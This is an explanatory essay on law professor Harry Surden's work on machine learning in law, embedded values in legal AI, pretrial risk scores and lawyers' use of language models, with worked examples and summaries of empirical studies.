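# Harry Surden on machine learning in law and the values embedded in legal AI

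## Surden's background and his account of machine learning in law

Harry Surden is a law professor at the University of Colorado who studies artificial intelligence (AI) in law. According to a CV on the law school's website, he worked as a programmer for Bloomberg and then Cisco between 1995 and 2001. The CV also says that he earned his law degree at Stanford in 2005, clerked for a federal judge, and joined the Colorado faculty in 2008. In 2006 he helped found CodeX, Stanford's center for legal informatics. Colorado Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Law* (2019) describes a prototype he worked on there that checked architects' electronic designs against local building codes. The law school's undated profile page, *Harry Surden*, lists his current posts as Hatfield Professor of Law, faculty director of the AI initiative at the university's Silicon Flatirons center, and associate director of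 CodeX.

Surden's articles *Machine Learning and Law* (2014) and *Artificial Intelligence and Law* (2019) explain how software can do legal work. *Values Embedded in Legal Artificial Intelligence* (2022) examines the preferences that designers build into such software, sometimes without meaning to. His later work concerns language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a user. In 2024 he published an essay in the *Fordham Law Review* on lawyers' use of these models, and in 2025 he and the law professor Andrew Coan published an article on asking them constitutional questions. This later work builds on an idea he first worked out for much simpler programs, that a machine can give a useful legal answer without understanding the question.

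### A definition and two families of systems

Surden defines AI as the use of technology to automate tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as playing chess, translating or driving. He admits that this definition leaves something out, since banks use AI to look for fraud among billions of card transactions, which no staff of people could do. But it has the advantage of not specifying how the machine works. A chess program counts as AI because a person needs planning and strategy to play chess, even if the program uses neither. In 2019 Surden thought that AI systems produced "intelligent results without intelligence", through processes that bore no resemblance to thinking.

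Surden divides successful AI systems into two types. A rules-based system applies if-then rules that people have written. A machine-learning system finds statistical patterns in example data and applies them to new cases. Many products combine the two. A self-driving car, for example, gets much of its driving behavior from training data, but engineers hand-code the rule that it stops at a stop sign. Research on AI and law began with rules-based systems. From the 1970s to the 1990s, much of the work involved modeling statutes and legal arguments in a form a computer could process. The field turned to machine learning only after about 2000.

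Surden uses tax-preparation software as his example of a rules-based system. Programmers work with tax lawyers to translate the provisions into code one by one. In his illustration, a law that taxes income above $91,000 at a marginal rate of 28% becomes "if income > 91,000, then tax rate = 28%".

He calls the example oversimplified. A marginal rate applies only to income above the threshold, which here is $91,000. Someone who earns $100,000 therefore owes 28% of the top $9,000, or $2,520, plus tax at lower rates on the rest. The coded rule omits the word "marginal", so a program that applied it literally to the whole income would charge $28,000. The tax bill would also jump at the threshold, because earning the 91,001st dollar would subject all the others to the higher rate. A faithful version would compute the tax on the top slice as 28% of (income − 91,000) whenever income exceeds 91,000.

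Surden's line could still be correct inside a larger program if the rest of the code applied "tax rate" only to the dollars over the threshold. But a programmer would still have to write the meaning of "marginal" into the code somewhere. So even a purely arithmetic provision needs someone to interpret it when turning it into code.

One advantage of rules-based systems is that anyone who can read the code can find the mistake just described. The computer can also chain rules together at a scale no person would attempt. Given one rule that charges on a certain credit card are business expenses and another on how the tax code treats business expenses, it will sort thousands of purchases correctly. It can also expose contradictions within a body of rules. But somebody must know the rules beforehand and be able to write them down.

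### The spam filter

Surden explains machine learning using the example of spam filtering, for which nobody can write a complete set of rules. Each message a user marks as spam gives the software a labeled example, and the software counts how often particular words appear in spam and in wanted mail. In the 2019 version of the example, it finds that 80% of emails containing the word "free" are spam, compared with 5% of emails generally. It then sends emails containing "free" to the spam folder, although no programmer entered the word as a warning sign.

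Those percentages do not show how well such a filter would work, because that depends on how many emails contain the word. Surden gives no counts. The following ones are assumed, and chosen to fit his percentages:

| | Spam | Wanted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "free" | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Does not contain "free" | 340 | 9,460 | 9,800 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The filter diverts all 200 emails that contain "free". It catches 160 pieces of spam, loses 40 wanted emails and lets 340 pieces of spam through. Emails containing "free" are sixteen times as likely as the average email to be spam, but filtering on that word still leaves about two thirds of the spam in the inbox. The filter's overall accuracy of 96.2% is misleading, because a filter that did nothing would sort 95% of the emails correctly.

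Adding signals makes the filter more accurate. In Surden's example, the user marks another hundred messages and the software detects a second pattern: emails from Belarus are much more likely than others to be spam. If 100 of the emails without "free" come from Belarus and 90 of those are spam, a filter that diverts emails with either signal misses 250 pieces of spam instead of 340. It also diverts ten more wanted emails, so total errors fall from 380 to 300.

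"Learning" here means only that the software performs better as it gets more examples, and Surden says in both articles that the word is a metaphor. The software can do this job without understanding what "free" means or that Belarus is a country.

### The 2014 thesis

*Machine Learning and Law* argues that computers can do some legal tasks without understanding them as people do. When Surden wrote it, there was a respectable argument that AI would hardly affect legal practice, because lawyers reason abstractly and by analogy when facts and law are uncertain, and computers could not. Surden largely accepted these premises but thought the conclusion too broad. Spam filters and translation software were already doing tasks that people do by understanding.

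His own argument goes like this:

1. Some of the tasks that people do by understanding leave patterns in data.
2. Such a pattern can sometimes serve as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the judgment that a person would make.
3. Software can detect the pattern and apply it to new cases without grasping what it means.
4. So for those tasks, software can come close to the result that a person in the same position would have reached, without that person's understanding.

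*Machine Learning*, a post on the Canadian legal site Slaw, quotes at length from a Stanford talk in which Surden laid out nearly these steps. He cautioned that only a subset of tasks would qualify, and only "occasionally". He called this an outcome-oriented view of intelligence, which judges whether the answer is good regardless of how the machine reached it.

The spam filter example makes the third step hard to dispute. The first two are empirical and have to be checked task by task. A lawyer who wants to know whether software can help with a given job must find out whether the job leaves a pattern and whether that pattern matches the judgment closely enough. The thesis is fairly modest and hard to refute, because it claims only that such tasks exist in law. The disagreement is over how many there are. Surden described them only roughly, as a "limited, but not insignificant" subset open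 to partial automation, and he explicitly denied that the technology of the day could automate most of what attorneys do.

Surden also set conditions for using machine learning in law: the technique has to suit the task, and its users have to know how accurate it is and allow for that. The results need only be "good enough" for the purpose. For example, a rough translation is adequate for finding out what a foreign contract is about, but not for signing it.

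The most important limit for law is that a proxy works only while new cases resemble the examples that produced it. The word "free" stops being a useful sign of spam once spammers write "complimentary" instead, although the emails mean the same thing and a human reader would still recognize them as spam. Similarly, a legal case may depend on a fact that no earlier case contained, which makes the pattern in earlier cases a poor guide. A person who understands *why* those cases came out as they did can still reason about the new one. Past decisions may also carry bias into the pattern, a problem Surden took up later.

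### What the software does and what the lawyer keeps

Surden's best example from legal practice is document review. In an American lawsuit, each side must hand over documents that bear on the dispute, and large commercial cases can involve hundreds of thousands or even millions of them. Attorneys used to read them one at a time, but from the mid-2000s "predictive coding" took over part of the work. Lawyers supply example documents, and the software looks for patterns that separate the relevant from the irrelevant, such as words that tend to appear in harassing emails in a sexual harassment case. Even a crude filter that removes documents dated well away from the events in question helps. The attorneys then read the remaining documents and decide whether each is relevant and whether it is privileged, meaning that the client may lawfully withhold it.

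In this design, which Surden calls a human in the loop, the system does what it can and leaves the difficult decisions to a person. He gives the example of a self-driving car. After an accident blocks a road, the police may wave traffic onto the sidewalk, a situation that the car's training data didn't cover. The car can call a remote operator, who looks through its sensors, steers it past the obstruction and hands control back.

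The comparison makes document review look slightly better than it is. The car stops and requests help because its system has detected a problem. A document filter gives no such warning when it assigns a low score to an important email written in an unfamiliar style, with none of the usual signals, and discards it. Surden writes that a person still decides in the end whether a document is relevant, but this is true only of the documents that reach a person. If the 500 spam messages in the table above were relevant documents, the lawyers would read 200 documents, correctly throw out 40 of them, and never see 340 that they needed. Working tools use far more than one signal, and lawyers can read a sample of the discards to estimate how much they are missing. Even so, the reviewer is much better placed to catch wrongly included documents than wrongly excluded ones.

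Lawyers have always estimated the odds of legal outcomes for their clients. A lawyer might put the chance of an early settlement at 80% from experience alone, whereas software can compute a figure from the records of similar cases. In 2014 Surden pointed to a model by Daniel Martin Katz and colleagues that predicted US Supreme Court decisions from the justices' past votes, and he considered its predictions very good. Slaw reports that Katz expected lawyers and software together to do better than lawyers alone.

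The lawyer has to judge whether the client's case resembles the cases the prediction is based on. According to Colorado Law, Surden warns that prediction is difficult when the facts are unusual. Those are also the cases in which a client most wants advice, since a lawyer can often handle a routine dispute from memory. The software is therefore most reliable in routine cases, where the lawyer needs it least. Even there, a reliable figure corrects overconfidence and gives the client a better basis for budgeting than instinct.

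Software is also useful for contracts because there can be so many to read. A company that buys another has to know what is in the contracts it is taking over, and software can review them in bulk and flag clauses that raise legal issues. It can also assemble a first draft of a contract from standard parts. In 2019, Surden described such output as a rough first pass. Lawyers decided whether a flagged clause mattered to the deal, and in complex transactions they produced the finished agreement.

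Uptake of machine learning in law was uneven. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computation, lists legal search, document review and contract analysis among the commercial successes. One contract-analysis product, DiligenceEngine, dates from 2010. But in 2021 Surden still wrote that machine learning in law was not extremely widespread.

### Which tasks suit the software

By 2019 Surden had turned these examples into a set of criteria. AI at the time worked best on tasks with definite right answers, such as deciding whether an email is spam or a chess player is in checkmate. AI also needed an underlying pattern or structure. Translation software, for example, can use the fact that "king" tends to appear near "monarch" more often than near unrelated words. And people had to be able to capture the relevant information in a form that a computer could process, as doctors can when they list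 the symptoms that point to a disease. Tasks where fast calculation gives an advantage were also promising.

Surden thought that software would do poorly at work that is abstract, value-laden or open-ended. Such work includes applying concepts such as "reasonableness", which require a grasp of meaning, and writing an original and persuasive essay. It also includes deciding where a city should place a homeless shelter, which has no objective answer in the data because the choice trades some people's interests against others'. In legal practice, this meant that people would still do the counseling, advocacy, problem-solving and strategy.

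How well a task meets these criteria depends on how it is phrased. Machine learning is suited to predicting how a court will rule in a case, but not to deciding how it should rule. The prediction has a definite answer that everyone will know in a year or two, and past rulings supply a pattern, whereas the question of how the court should rule is abstract and often value-laden. Outcome prediction makes machine learning usable in law by replacing the second question with the first. That does no harm when a lawyer is advising a client, who wants to know what will happen, but it would be a serious mistake for a judge to do the same.

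Surden's two articles appear to conflict on how much data law has. In 2014 he stressed how much of legal practice consists of producing and organizing text, which suggests abundant data. In 2019 he called high-quality data in law comparatively scarce outside particular niches. Both can be true, because the systems he described worked best with something like a table of labeled examples, and people must capture information from briefs and other legal texts to create one.

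Surden said that these judgments applied to the systems of 2019. He thought discussions of law and policy should look no more than about five years ahead, because most authors, himself included, predict technology badly beyond that. Within that time, language models passed several of the limits he had described, including the inability to write a persuasive essay.

However, his criteria rest on two different reasons for keeping a task away from software, only one of which is capability. He describes automation of contested social choices as "both ineffective and possibly inappropriate". He gives the same two reasons in his account of the human in the loop, where a system should defer to a person either because the decision is beyond its ability or because society does not think a computer should make it. Improvements in software weaken the first reason every year but don't affect the second,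 which depends on who ought to choose between the values at stake.

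## How values enter legal AI systems

Legal software can favor some values over others without anyone intending it. Surden (2022), in *Values Embedded in Legal Artificial Intelligence*, says a technology has embedded values if its use promotes some social values or inhibits others. His first example comes from the political theorist Langdon Winner. In the 1930s, New York planners reportedly built highway overpasses too low for buses, which kept poorer and minority residents out of the suburbs. Surden warns that the story may be apocryphal, but his argument doesn't depend on it. He thinks most values are embedded by accident, through decisions engineers make for cost or convenience, and that accidental embedding can do as much harm as deliberate embedding.

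An embedded value also differs from a programming error. The coded tax rule that left out the word "marginal" was an error, and any tax lawyer who read it would correct it. Correcting errors does not remove an embedded value, because the program already works as its makers wanted and the dispute is over whose interests it favors.

Surden acknowledges the reasonable objection that a design may embed no value if an engineer chose it for purely technical reasons. His definition avoids this objection because it depends only on effects. In *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2024) reject the word "embedded". They argue that values belong to the social arrangements around a system and cannot be inside a computational artifact. Pretrial risk scores, discussed below, give this argument some support.

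Surden's chapter for an Oxford handbook, which he circulated as *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Law* (2019), sets out the values he most wants to protect. Several concern the decision itself: equal treatment, an independent and unbiased judge, reasons for the outcome, and results based on law and facts rather than status or power. Others protect the person before the court, such as due process, the right to appeal and access to justice. He also wants laws to be public, fair in design and honestly applied, and he counts efficiency as a legal value. These values can conflict, since appeals and written reasons take time, so Surden asks how AI might change the balance between them as well as whether it weakens any one. The abstract of the published version, *Ethics of AI in Law* (2020), adds that AI could strengthen these values.

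### Arrest records and design choices

Machine-learning software learns whatever patterns are in its examples, including patterns that the police created. In his 2019 article *Artificial Intelligence and Law*, Surden imagines software that learns from past arrests to compute a risk score, an estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss court. If the police arrest some minorities more often than other people for the same offense, the software may learn that bias along with any real differences in offending.

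Software that learns from arrest records can rate one group as riskier than another even when both behave alike. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 people in each of two groups reoffend, and that the police arrest half of the reoffenders in the first group but only a quarter in the second. The records then show 100 reoffenders per 1,000 people in the first group and 50 in the second, so the software will tend to rate the first group twice as risky. This can happen without any data on race if something else in the records, such as zip codes, correlates with race.

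Testing the software against later arrests would make the bias look like accuracy. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, point out that bad data distort a model's evaluation in the same way as its training. Studies often measure reoffending by new arrests or convictions. The reviewers put more trust in outcomes such as missed court dates, which depend less on where the police patrol.

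Values also enter through the design of the model, which better records would not prevent. Designers decide which data to use, how to weight them, how to test the model and what to emphasize in the report that a judge reads. Surden calls these choices subjective, and some have no technically correct answer. For example, someone has to decide how high a risk must be to count as "high". Lowering the threshold identifies more people who will reoffend, but it also labels more people high-risk who would not.

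Fairness between groups requires a similar choice. The following numbers are again assumed:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 400 | 200 |
| Labeled high risk | 400 | 200 |
| Labeled high risk and reoffend | 240 | 120 |
| Labeled high risk but do not reoffend | 160 | 80 |

In both groups, 60% of the people labeled dangerous reoffend, and 60% of the reoffenders are labeled dangerous. But among people who would not have reoffended, 160 of 600 in group A (27%) are also labeled dangerous, compared with 80 of 800 in group B (10%). Such people are therefore almost three times as likely to be labeled dangerous if they are in group A. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain, no realistic model can equalize all of these rates when the groups reoffend at different rates. A model will therefore provide one kind of equality but not another, even if its designer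 never considered the question.

Even the choice of what to predict favors some interests. A conventional risk score estimates what a defendant will do if released without bail. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, argue that a judge also needs to know whether bail would change what the defendant does. Among defendants with the same score, bail might prevent a crime by one, make no difference to another and make a third more likely to offend. A tool that reports only this score encourages judges to treat all three alike, and it leaves out the damage done by jailing people who would have harmed no one.

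### Law written as code

The third route affects rules-based systems. Many legal provisions have several reasonable readings, and nobody knows which is right until a judge or another official chooses one. Programmers have to pick a reading before then, because the software must produce an answer. Surden's example is TurboTax, the American tax-preparation program. Employees of its maker, Intuit, decide what unclear parts of the income tax code mean, and millions of filers adopt their readings without knowing that there was a choice.

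US law generally allows a home office deduction only for space used "exclusively" for business. An accountant who reads that rule generously, and accepts a desk where a child sometimes does homework, affects a few clients, while the same reading in popular software changes what a large number of people pay. It may never come before a judge if neither the filers nor the tax authority notices it. A strict reading could be even harder to detect, since people who never claim a deduction have nothing to dispute.

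TurboTax users can override an answer or hire someone else, but applicants for public benefits may not have that option. Surden notes that agencies have written the conditions for approving applications into software, and that these programs sometimes determine the outcome entirely. When they do, the programmer's reading of the law works much like an official ruling, but without the hearing or published reasons that might come with one.

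### Removing practical limits

Sometimes a new system changes the balance between values by making something easier. Surden gives the example of American court filings, which were public even in the paper era and routinely contained social security numbers and financial details. Anyone who wanted those details had to search through paper files at the courthouse, so in practice litigants had a fair amount of privacy. That protection disappeared when the records went online, although their legal status had not changed. The same happened with property deeds, voter registrations and campaign contributions, which anyone can now combine into a profile of one person.

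Surden argues that cost and inconvenience sometimes protect a value that no rule protects. Machine learning removes more of these obstacles because it can infer facts that nobody disclosed, such as a person's sexual orientation from their social connections. It also makes it easier to find stand-ins for characteristics that the law forbids officials to consider. Police use of facial recognition, which he described in 2019, fits the same pattern. Officers could always look at faces in a crowd, but without it they could not compare every face with a database.

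This argument could also be used to defend harmful inconvenience, such as the kind that keeps poor people from using the courts and reporters from finding misconduct in public files. Surden does not claim that the paper system was better. He argues that engineers traded privacy for easier access as a side effect of modernizing the files. A legislature that wanted to keep the old level of privacy would now have to write it into law.

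### Why these choices go unnoticed

People know that a judge may be prejudiced, but they are less inclined to ask who made the decisions behind a computer's output, because a computer has no emotions and its output appears to follow from the data. Surden thinks even the people who build legal software can overlook these decisions. A programmer translating a statute into code may believe the work is purely technical. Some machine-learning models are also so complex that their developers cannot explain a particular result.

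Surden illustrates the effect with a report giving a defendant an 80.2% chance of reoffending. The decimal makes the figure look like a measurement. But even if the model is accurate, about two in ten people with that score will not reoffend, and the score can't be used to tell which ones. The ".2" is also almost certainly meaningless. If 802 of 1,000 comparable defendants had reoffended, sampling error would leave a margin of about 2.5 percentage points either way. Estimating the rate to within a tenth of a point would take data on about 600,000 defendants.

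The accuracy that Surden assumes for the sake of argument is uncertain. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that very few studies check whether, for example, about 10% of people given a 10% risk of reoffending do reoffend. Studies more often test how well the tools rank people by risk, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Six pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73.

### Do judges defer to risk scores?

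Surden worries that judges will give risk scores too much weight. The best evidence on whether they do comes from randomized trials of the Public Safety Assessment, which dozens of American jurisdictions use when deciding whether to release people before trial. It uses a defendant's age and criminal history to give separate scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and of committing a new crime, and it flags a risk of violence. A local formula then turns these ratings into a recommendation.

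*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports on the first of these trials, in Dane County, Wisconsin. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff gave the judge the assessment only if the case number was even. The researchers analyzed 1,891 cases from the first year. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) compared the judge's decisions with the tool's recommendations. The table combines their counts. A signature bond releases a defendant on a signed promise to return, without payment.

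| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bonds | 705 (74.8%) | 705 (74.4%) |
| Decisions matching the recommendation | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |
| Cash bail where the tool recommended it | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Cash bail where the tool recommended a signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |

Judges who never saw the recommendation matched it 70% of the time, so a high rate of agreement does not by itself show deference. Seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. The overall release rate hardly changed because the judges set bail more often for people the tool rated as risky and less often for the others. This matters for Surden's argument because a tool can affect which people stay in jail even when the total number stays the same.

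The score did not make the decisions more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a decision as wrong if the judge set bail for someone who would have caused no trouble or released someone who would have caused trouble. The error rate was the same in both groups. Automatically following the tool would have led to worse decisions, mainly because it would have imposed bail unnecessarily.

The county adopted the assessment four years before it knew the effect, whatever individual judges did with the score. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that all eligible defendants in custody would get the assessment from January 2020. The Dane County Community Justice Council heard the trial's results in January 2024, according to its *2024 Year in Review*.

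A larger trial in Utah found a clearer influence. Imai, Shin and colleagues studied 9,855 first arrests in four counties, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. Judges released 18.3% of defendants without cash bail when they did not have the score and 23.6% when they did, an increase of nearly 30% and well beyond what chance would produce in groups of that size. Judges still set bail against a recommendation to release in 46.1% of the cases with a score. Their agreement with the recommendations rose by about six points, much as it had in Wisconsin.

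In Dane County the recommendations were harsher than the judges were, while in Utah they were more lenient. The ratings work the same way everywhere, but each place has its own judges and its own formula for turning ratings into recommendations. This supports Johnson and Verdicchio's view of where the values lie, or at least means that nobody can determine a risk score's effect from its code alone.

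Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, writing before the Utah results, concluded that risk scores had at most modest effects and that judges showed no sign of over-relying on them. They cite research by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac in Virginia, where a sentencing tool's influence declined over time. The Utah figures suggest that "modest" slightly understates the effect in some courts, but judges there still overrode the tool constantly. The evidence therefore counts against a strong version of Surden's worry, in which judges simply do what the computer recommends. It bears less directly on the version he stated, because these judges saw whole numbers from 1 to 6, which look much less exact than 80.2%, and because one cannot tell from agreement rates whether a judge followed the score when it was wrong.

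The results may also depend on which judges took part. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) examines this by rerunning the Dane County data with simulated judges who vary in how strongly they respond to the score.

### The comparison with human judges

The law professor Andrew Woods makes a broader objection in *Robophobia* (2022). He argues that people hold machines to a higher standard than humans, and that this prejudice does harm of its own. On this view, bias or opacity in a risk score is a reason to reject it only if the score is worse than the judge who would otherwise decide alone.

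Judges do not set a high standard for legal AI to meet. Experiments that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review found that irrelevant numbers and hindsight sway judges, and asylum outcomes differ greatly between judges who receive cases at random. Judges' explanations are also unreliable, so their reasoning can be as hard to inspect as a model's. In one study of bail, judges said they weighed many factors but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation.

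Direct comparisons of algorithms with judges give mixed results. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues simulated replacing judges' bail decisions with those of a machine-learning model. They estimated that the model could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime, while reducing racial disparities. But in Dane County the simpler Public Safety Assessment did worse than the judges, so Woods's question has to be answered separately for each tool and court.

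Surden accepts part of the objection. He writes that bias in human decisions has always been difficult to detect and that machine learning may help to expose it. Kleinberg's study is a good example, and its findings are useful even if no court ever adopts the model. The model showed that judges tended to release high-risk defendants whose current charge was minor and to treat low-risk defendants as dangerous when the charge was serious.

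The comparison leaves out who made the choice and for how many people. A biased judge affects one courtroom, and the judge's rulings can be reversed on appeal, while a questionable threshold in a widely used tool affects every court that adopts it. Scale also helps, because correcting the tool corrects it everywhere, but only if someone has noticed the problem. The comparison also depends on values. Imai, Shin and colleagues found that whether Utah's judges did better with the score depended on how heavily one weighs the harm of imposing bail against the harm of a new crime.

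### Remedies and their limits

Surden points to research on checking data for bias, training models to give more proportionate results, and explaining opaque models in terms people can understand. In 2022 he thought little of this research had reached the legal AI systems then coming into wide use, and he urged their developers to follow it. These methods help most with accidental bias. They cannot remove the conflict between the definitions of fairness in the table above, which someone still has to settle.

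He also warns that fixing a technical fault can give the false impression that the legal problem behind it is solved. The Public Safety Assessment illustrates this because it is already easy to interpret. Its printout lists its nine inputs and the events in the defendant's record that produced them, so a judge can see exactly why a defendant scored 5. But the printout does not show whether the police who made the arrests treated people equally, or why a defendant who can afford bail should go home while another with the same score stays in jail.

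## Language models in legal practice

Most of the legal software Surden studied before 2022 did one narrow job. A contract-review program of that period could label "This agreement is governed by the laws of the state of California" as a governing-law clause, because lawyers had already labeled many similar clauses. If asked what follows from choosing California law, it would have produced nonsense. A language model can answer that question, and Surden's *ChatGPT, AI Large Language Models, and Law* (2024) explains how it does so for lawyers with no technical training.

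### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes its answer one word at a time. Given "What is the capital of France?", it assigns a probability to each of more than 50,000 words (strictly, word fragments called tokens), picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each probability depends on the prompt and everything the model has written so far, so earlier words influence later ones. For example, "loudly" is more likely after "A dog barks", and "fetch" is more likely after "A dog plays". The choice of word is partly random by design, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

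To calculate with words, the model represents each one as a list of numbers, and words with related meanings have similar lists. The transformer, a design Google researchers published in 2017, then adjusts each word's numbers to fit its context. Surden's example is "I am looking for a new phone. Can you tell me about apples?" Suppose each word had only two numbers, one for electronics and one for food, with "apples" at (0.5, 0.5) and "phone" at (0.9, 0.1). If the model gave the two words equal weight, "apples" would move to (0.7, 0.3), and the answer would more likely be about iPhones than fruit. This weighting mechanism is called attention, and real models learn the weights and use far longer lists.

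Attention also limits how much text a model can read at once. It compares words in pairs, so the computation grows with the square of the input's length. Lengthening an 8,000-word input by 1,000 words raises the number of pairs from 64 million to 81 million, or about 27%. Surden mistakenly writes that this would take about a million times more computation. His broader point is still right, since a million-word input has more than 15,000 times as many pairs as an 8,000-word one.

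The model gets its numbers from training. At first they are random, and it might complete "The capital of France is" with "tree". The training software compares this guess with the next word in the original text, then adjusts the numbers to make "Paris" more likely. A standard measure of the error is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct word. The error is 3.9 when p is 2% and 0.9 when p is 40%. Spam filters need people to label their examples, but a language model's training text already contains the correct next word, so the software can learn from billions of pages.

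A model with only this training continues text well but often fails to follow instructions. OpenAI hired contractors to write good answers to thousands of questions and trained its GPT-3 model further on them. People also compared alternative answers, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict their preferences and used it to help tune GPT-3. The result was ChatGPT, released in November 2022.

Nothing in this process checks whether a statement is true. A case citation has a regular form, with two parties, a volume, a page and a year, so a model can assemble a convincing one for a case that does not exist. Such inventions, called hallucinations, are less likely when the prompt contains the answer, for example if a lawyer pastes in pages of a copyright treatise before asking about fair use. Many legal products automate this through retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches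 a database and adds the relevant documents to the prompt before the model answers. This can still fail if the search finds the wrong case or the model misreads a relevant one.

### How Surden changed his mind

In 2019, Surden doubted that software could write a persuasive essay and saw little evidence that general AI, with something like a person's range of abilities, would arrive within five to ten years. In a 2024 keynote, which Colorado Law's law review published in 2025, he says that ChatGPT surprised him and most other researchers. His forecast about general AI covers the years to 2029, so it could still prove right, but it looks much less likely to hold than it did. In a 2025 CU Boulder interview, *How to Embrace AI*, he recalls being "somewhat disappointed" by AI for 17 years and says that language models have brought the field much closer to machines that can think and reason.

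In the keynote, Surden compares old and new models on the same tasks. He wanted questions that a toddler could answer but that nobody was likely to have written about online. GPT-3 could produce the statement that apples grow on trees just by repeating its training data, so he asked how many legs an apple has. It answered, "An apple has four legs." GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 handled the question easily. In early 2022, GPT-3 also failed to produce a coherent motion for summary judgment, which asks a court to decide a case without a trial. In March 2023, GPT-4 drafted a motion that referred to the right facts and law and followed federal district court format. Surden judged it quite good, though imperfect.

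These demonstrations are better evidence of usefulness than of reasoning. Each is a single example that Surden picked, and GPT-3 had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Surden says that this later training drew out abilities the model already had. GPT-3 may therefore have failed in some cases only because it did not treat the text as a question.

Surden now says that models show emergent reasoning, an ability to solve problems for which nobody specifically trained them. He still holds his 2014 thesis that software reaches useful results through proxies, without understanding, although emergent reasoning seems to conflict with it. He reconciles the two by treating words such as "understanding" as functional metaphors. In nearly the same terms as in 2014, he writes that a model's output often approximates what a person who did understand would produce. He was less accurate about how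 much legal work such software could do. He had expected only a limited subset of tasks to have usable patterns, but learning to predict text gave models usable patterns for a great many tasks at once.

The harder question is whether models also inherit the main weakness of proxies, which fail when a new case differs from the examples. Doyle and Tucker, in *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember* (2026), designed an experiment to test this using damages, hearsay and noncompete agreements, on which American states have different rules. For each area, they wrote 8 to 12 sets of facts whose outcome depends on the rule, and gave models a rule most states follow, a rule few follow, or an invented one. Training data covers the majority rule most and the invented one least. A model that reasons from the rule it is given should do about equally well with all three,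 while one that relies on memory should tend to drift back to the answer under the majority rule. A lawyer in a state with an unusual rule should check for the same drift, however one describes what the model is doing.

### Advice to lawyers

Surden tells lawyers to treat a model like a top third-year law student working as an intern. The student's draft saves time, but a sensible lawyer would check it before sending it to a judge. He considers models most reliable at summarizing a document the user has pasted in and answering questions about it. They are also good at drafting short documents from examples. For legal analysis, he advises users to supply the relevant law and check the result.

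In one demonstration, GPT-4 analyzed a slip-and-fall case that Surden had made up and gave the plaintiff about a 30% chance of winning. Surden thought the analysis was at least as good as most of his students' work, and the estimate matched his own. But one match with a professor's estimate does not show that such estimates are accurate. As with risk scores, that would require comparing many of them with real outcomes.

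Surden's advice on confidentiality is stricter. Companies may train later models on what people type into free or cheap versions, and their staff may read it. He thinks the practical risk of a leak through training is probably low, but a lawyer who enters a client's secrets could also lose attorney-client privilege. For sensitive work he recommends specialized products such as Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's CoCounsel, which come with guarantees of security and privacy. He warns that these products can also be inaccurate.

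Comparing a model to a student is useful but slightly misleading about how to check the work. A supervisor can usually concentrate on the hard parts of a student's memo, since a competent student who looked up a case will at least have found a real one. A model may handle the hard argument well but invent a routine citation supporting it, so the lawyer has to open every source, including those that look too ordinary to need checking.

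### What the evidence shows

Some lawyers still skip this step. The Colorado Sun (2025) reports that a federal judge in Denver ordered two attorneys for Mike Lindell, the chief executive of MyPillow, to pay $3,000 each. They had used AI to prepare a filing with nearly 30 defective citations, some to cases that did not exist. Maura Grossman, an adjunct law professor quoted in Connecticut Public's *A recent high-profile case of AI hallucination serves as a stark warning* (2025), called the fines reasonably light for lawyers who should have known better. Such failures keep happening, but their rate is unknown because nobody counts the filings in which AI made no mistake or a lawyer caught it.

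The best-known estimate of how often legal research tools hallucinate comes from *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), in which Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford put more than 200 legal questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it, so the test covered more than invented cases. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, and GPT-4 on its own did so more often. The results support Surden's advice to prefer specialized products and to check them anyway. However, the researchers ran the tests in 2024, so the figures do not describe the products on sale now.

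Even so, a randomized trial suggests that the benefits are large. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues had law students complete six legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview model, with a specialized product called Vincent AI, or with no AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work. Productivity rose significantly in five of the six tasks, by 34% to 140% with o1-preview and by 38% to 115% with Vincent. The work done with o1-preview contained some hallucinations, while the work done with Vincent, which retrieves legal sources, contained about as many as the work done without AI. The students were close to the kind of junior worker in Surden's analogy, though unlike practicing lawyers, they did not risk losing clients.

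In 2025 Surden told CU Boulder that he treats ChatGPT's answers as background information that is "likely reliable 90% of the time", and that he often compares two or three models. That rough rate is good for a single question but poor for a long document. If a memo makes ten independent statements and each has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 35%. Comparing models helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because they learn from much of the same text and can make the same mistake. With independent errors, two models that are each wrong 10% of the time would both be wrong on only 1% of questions.

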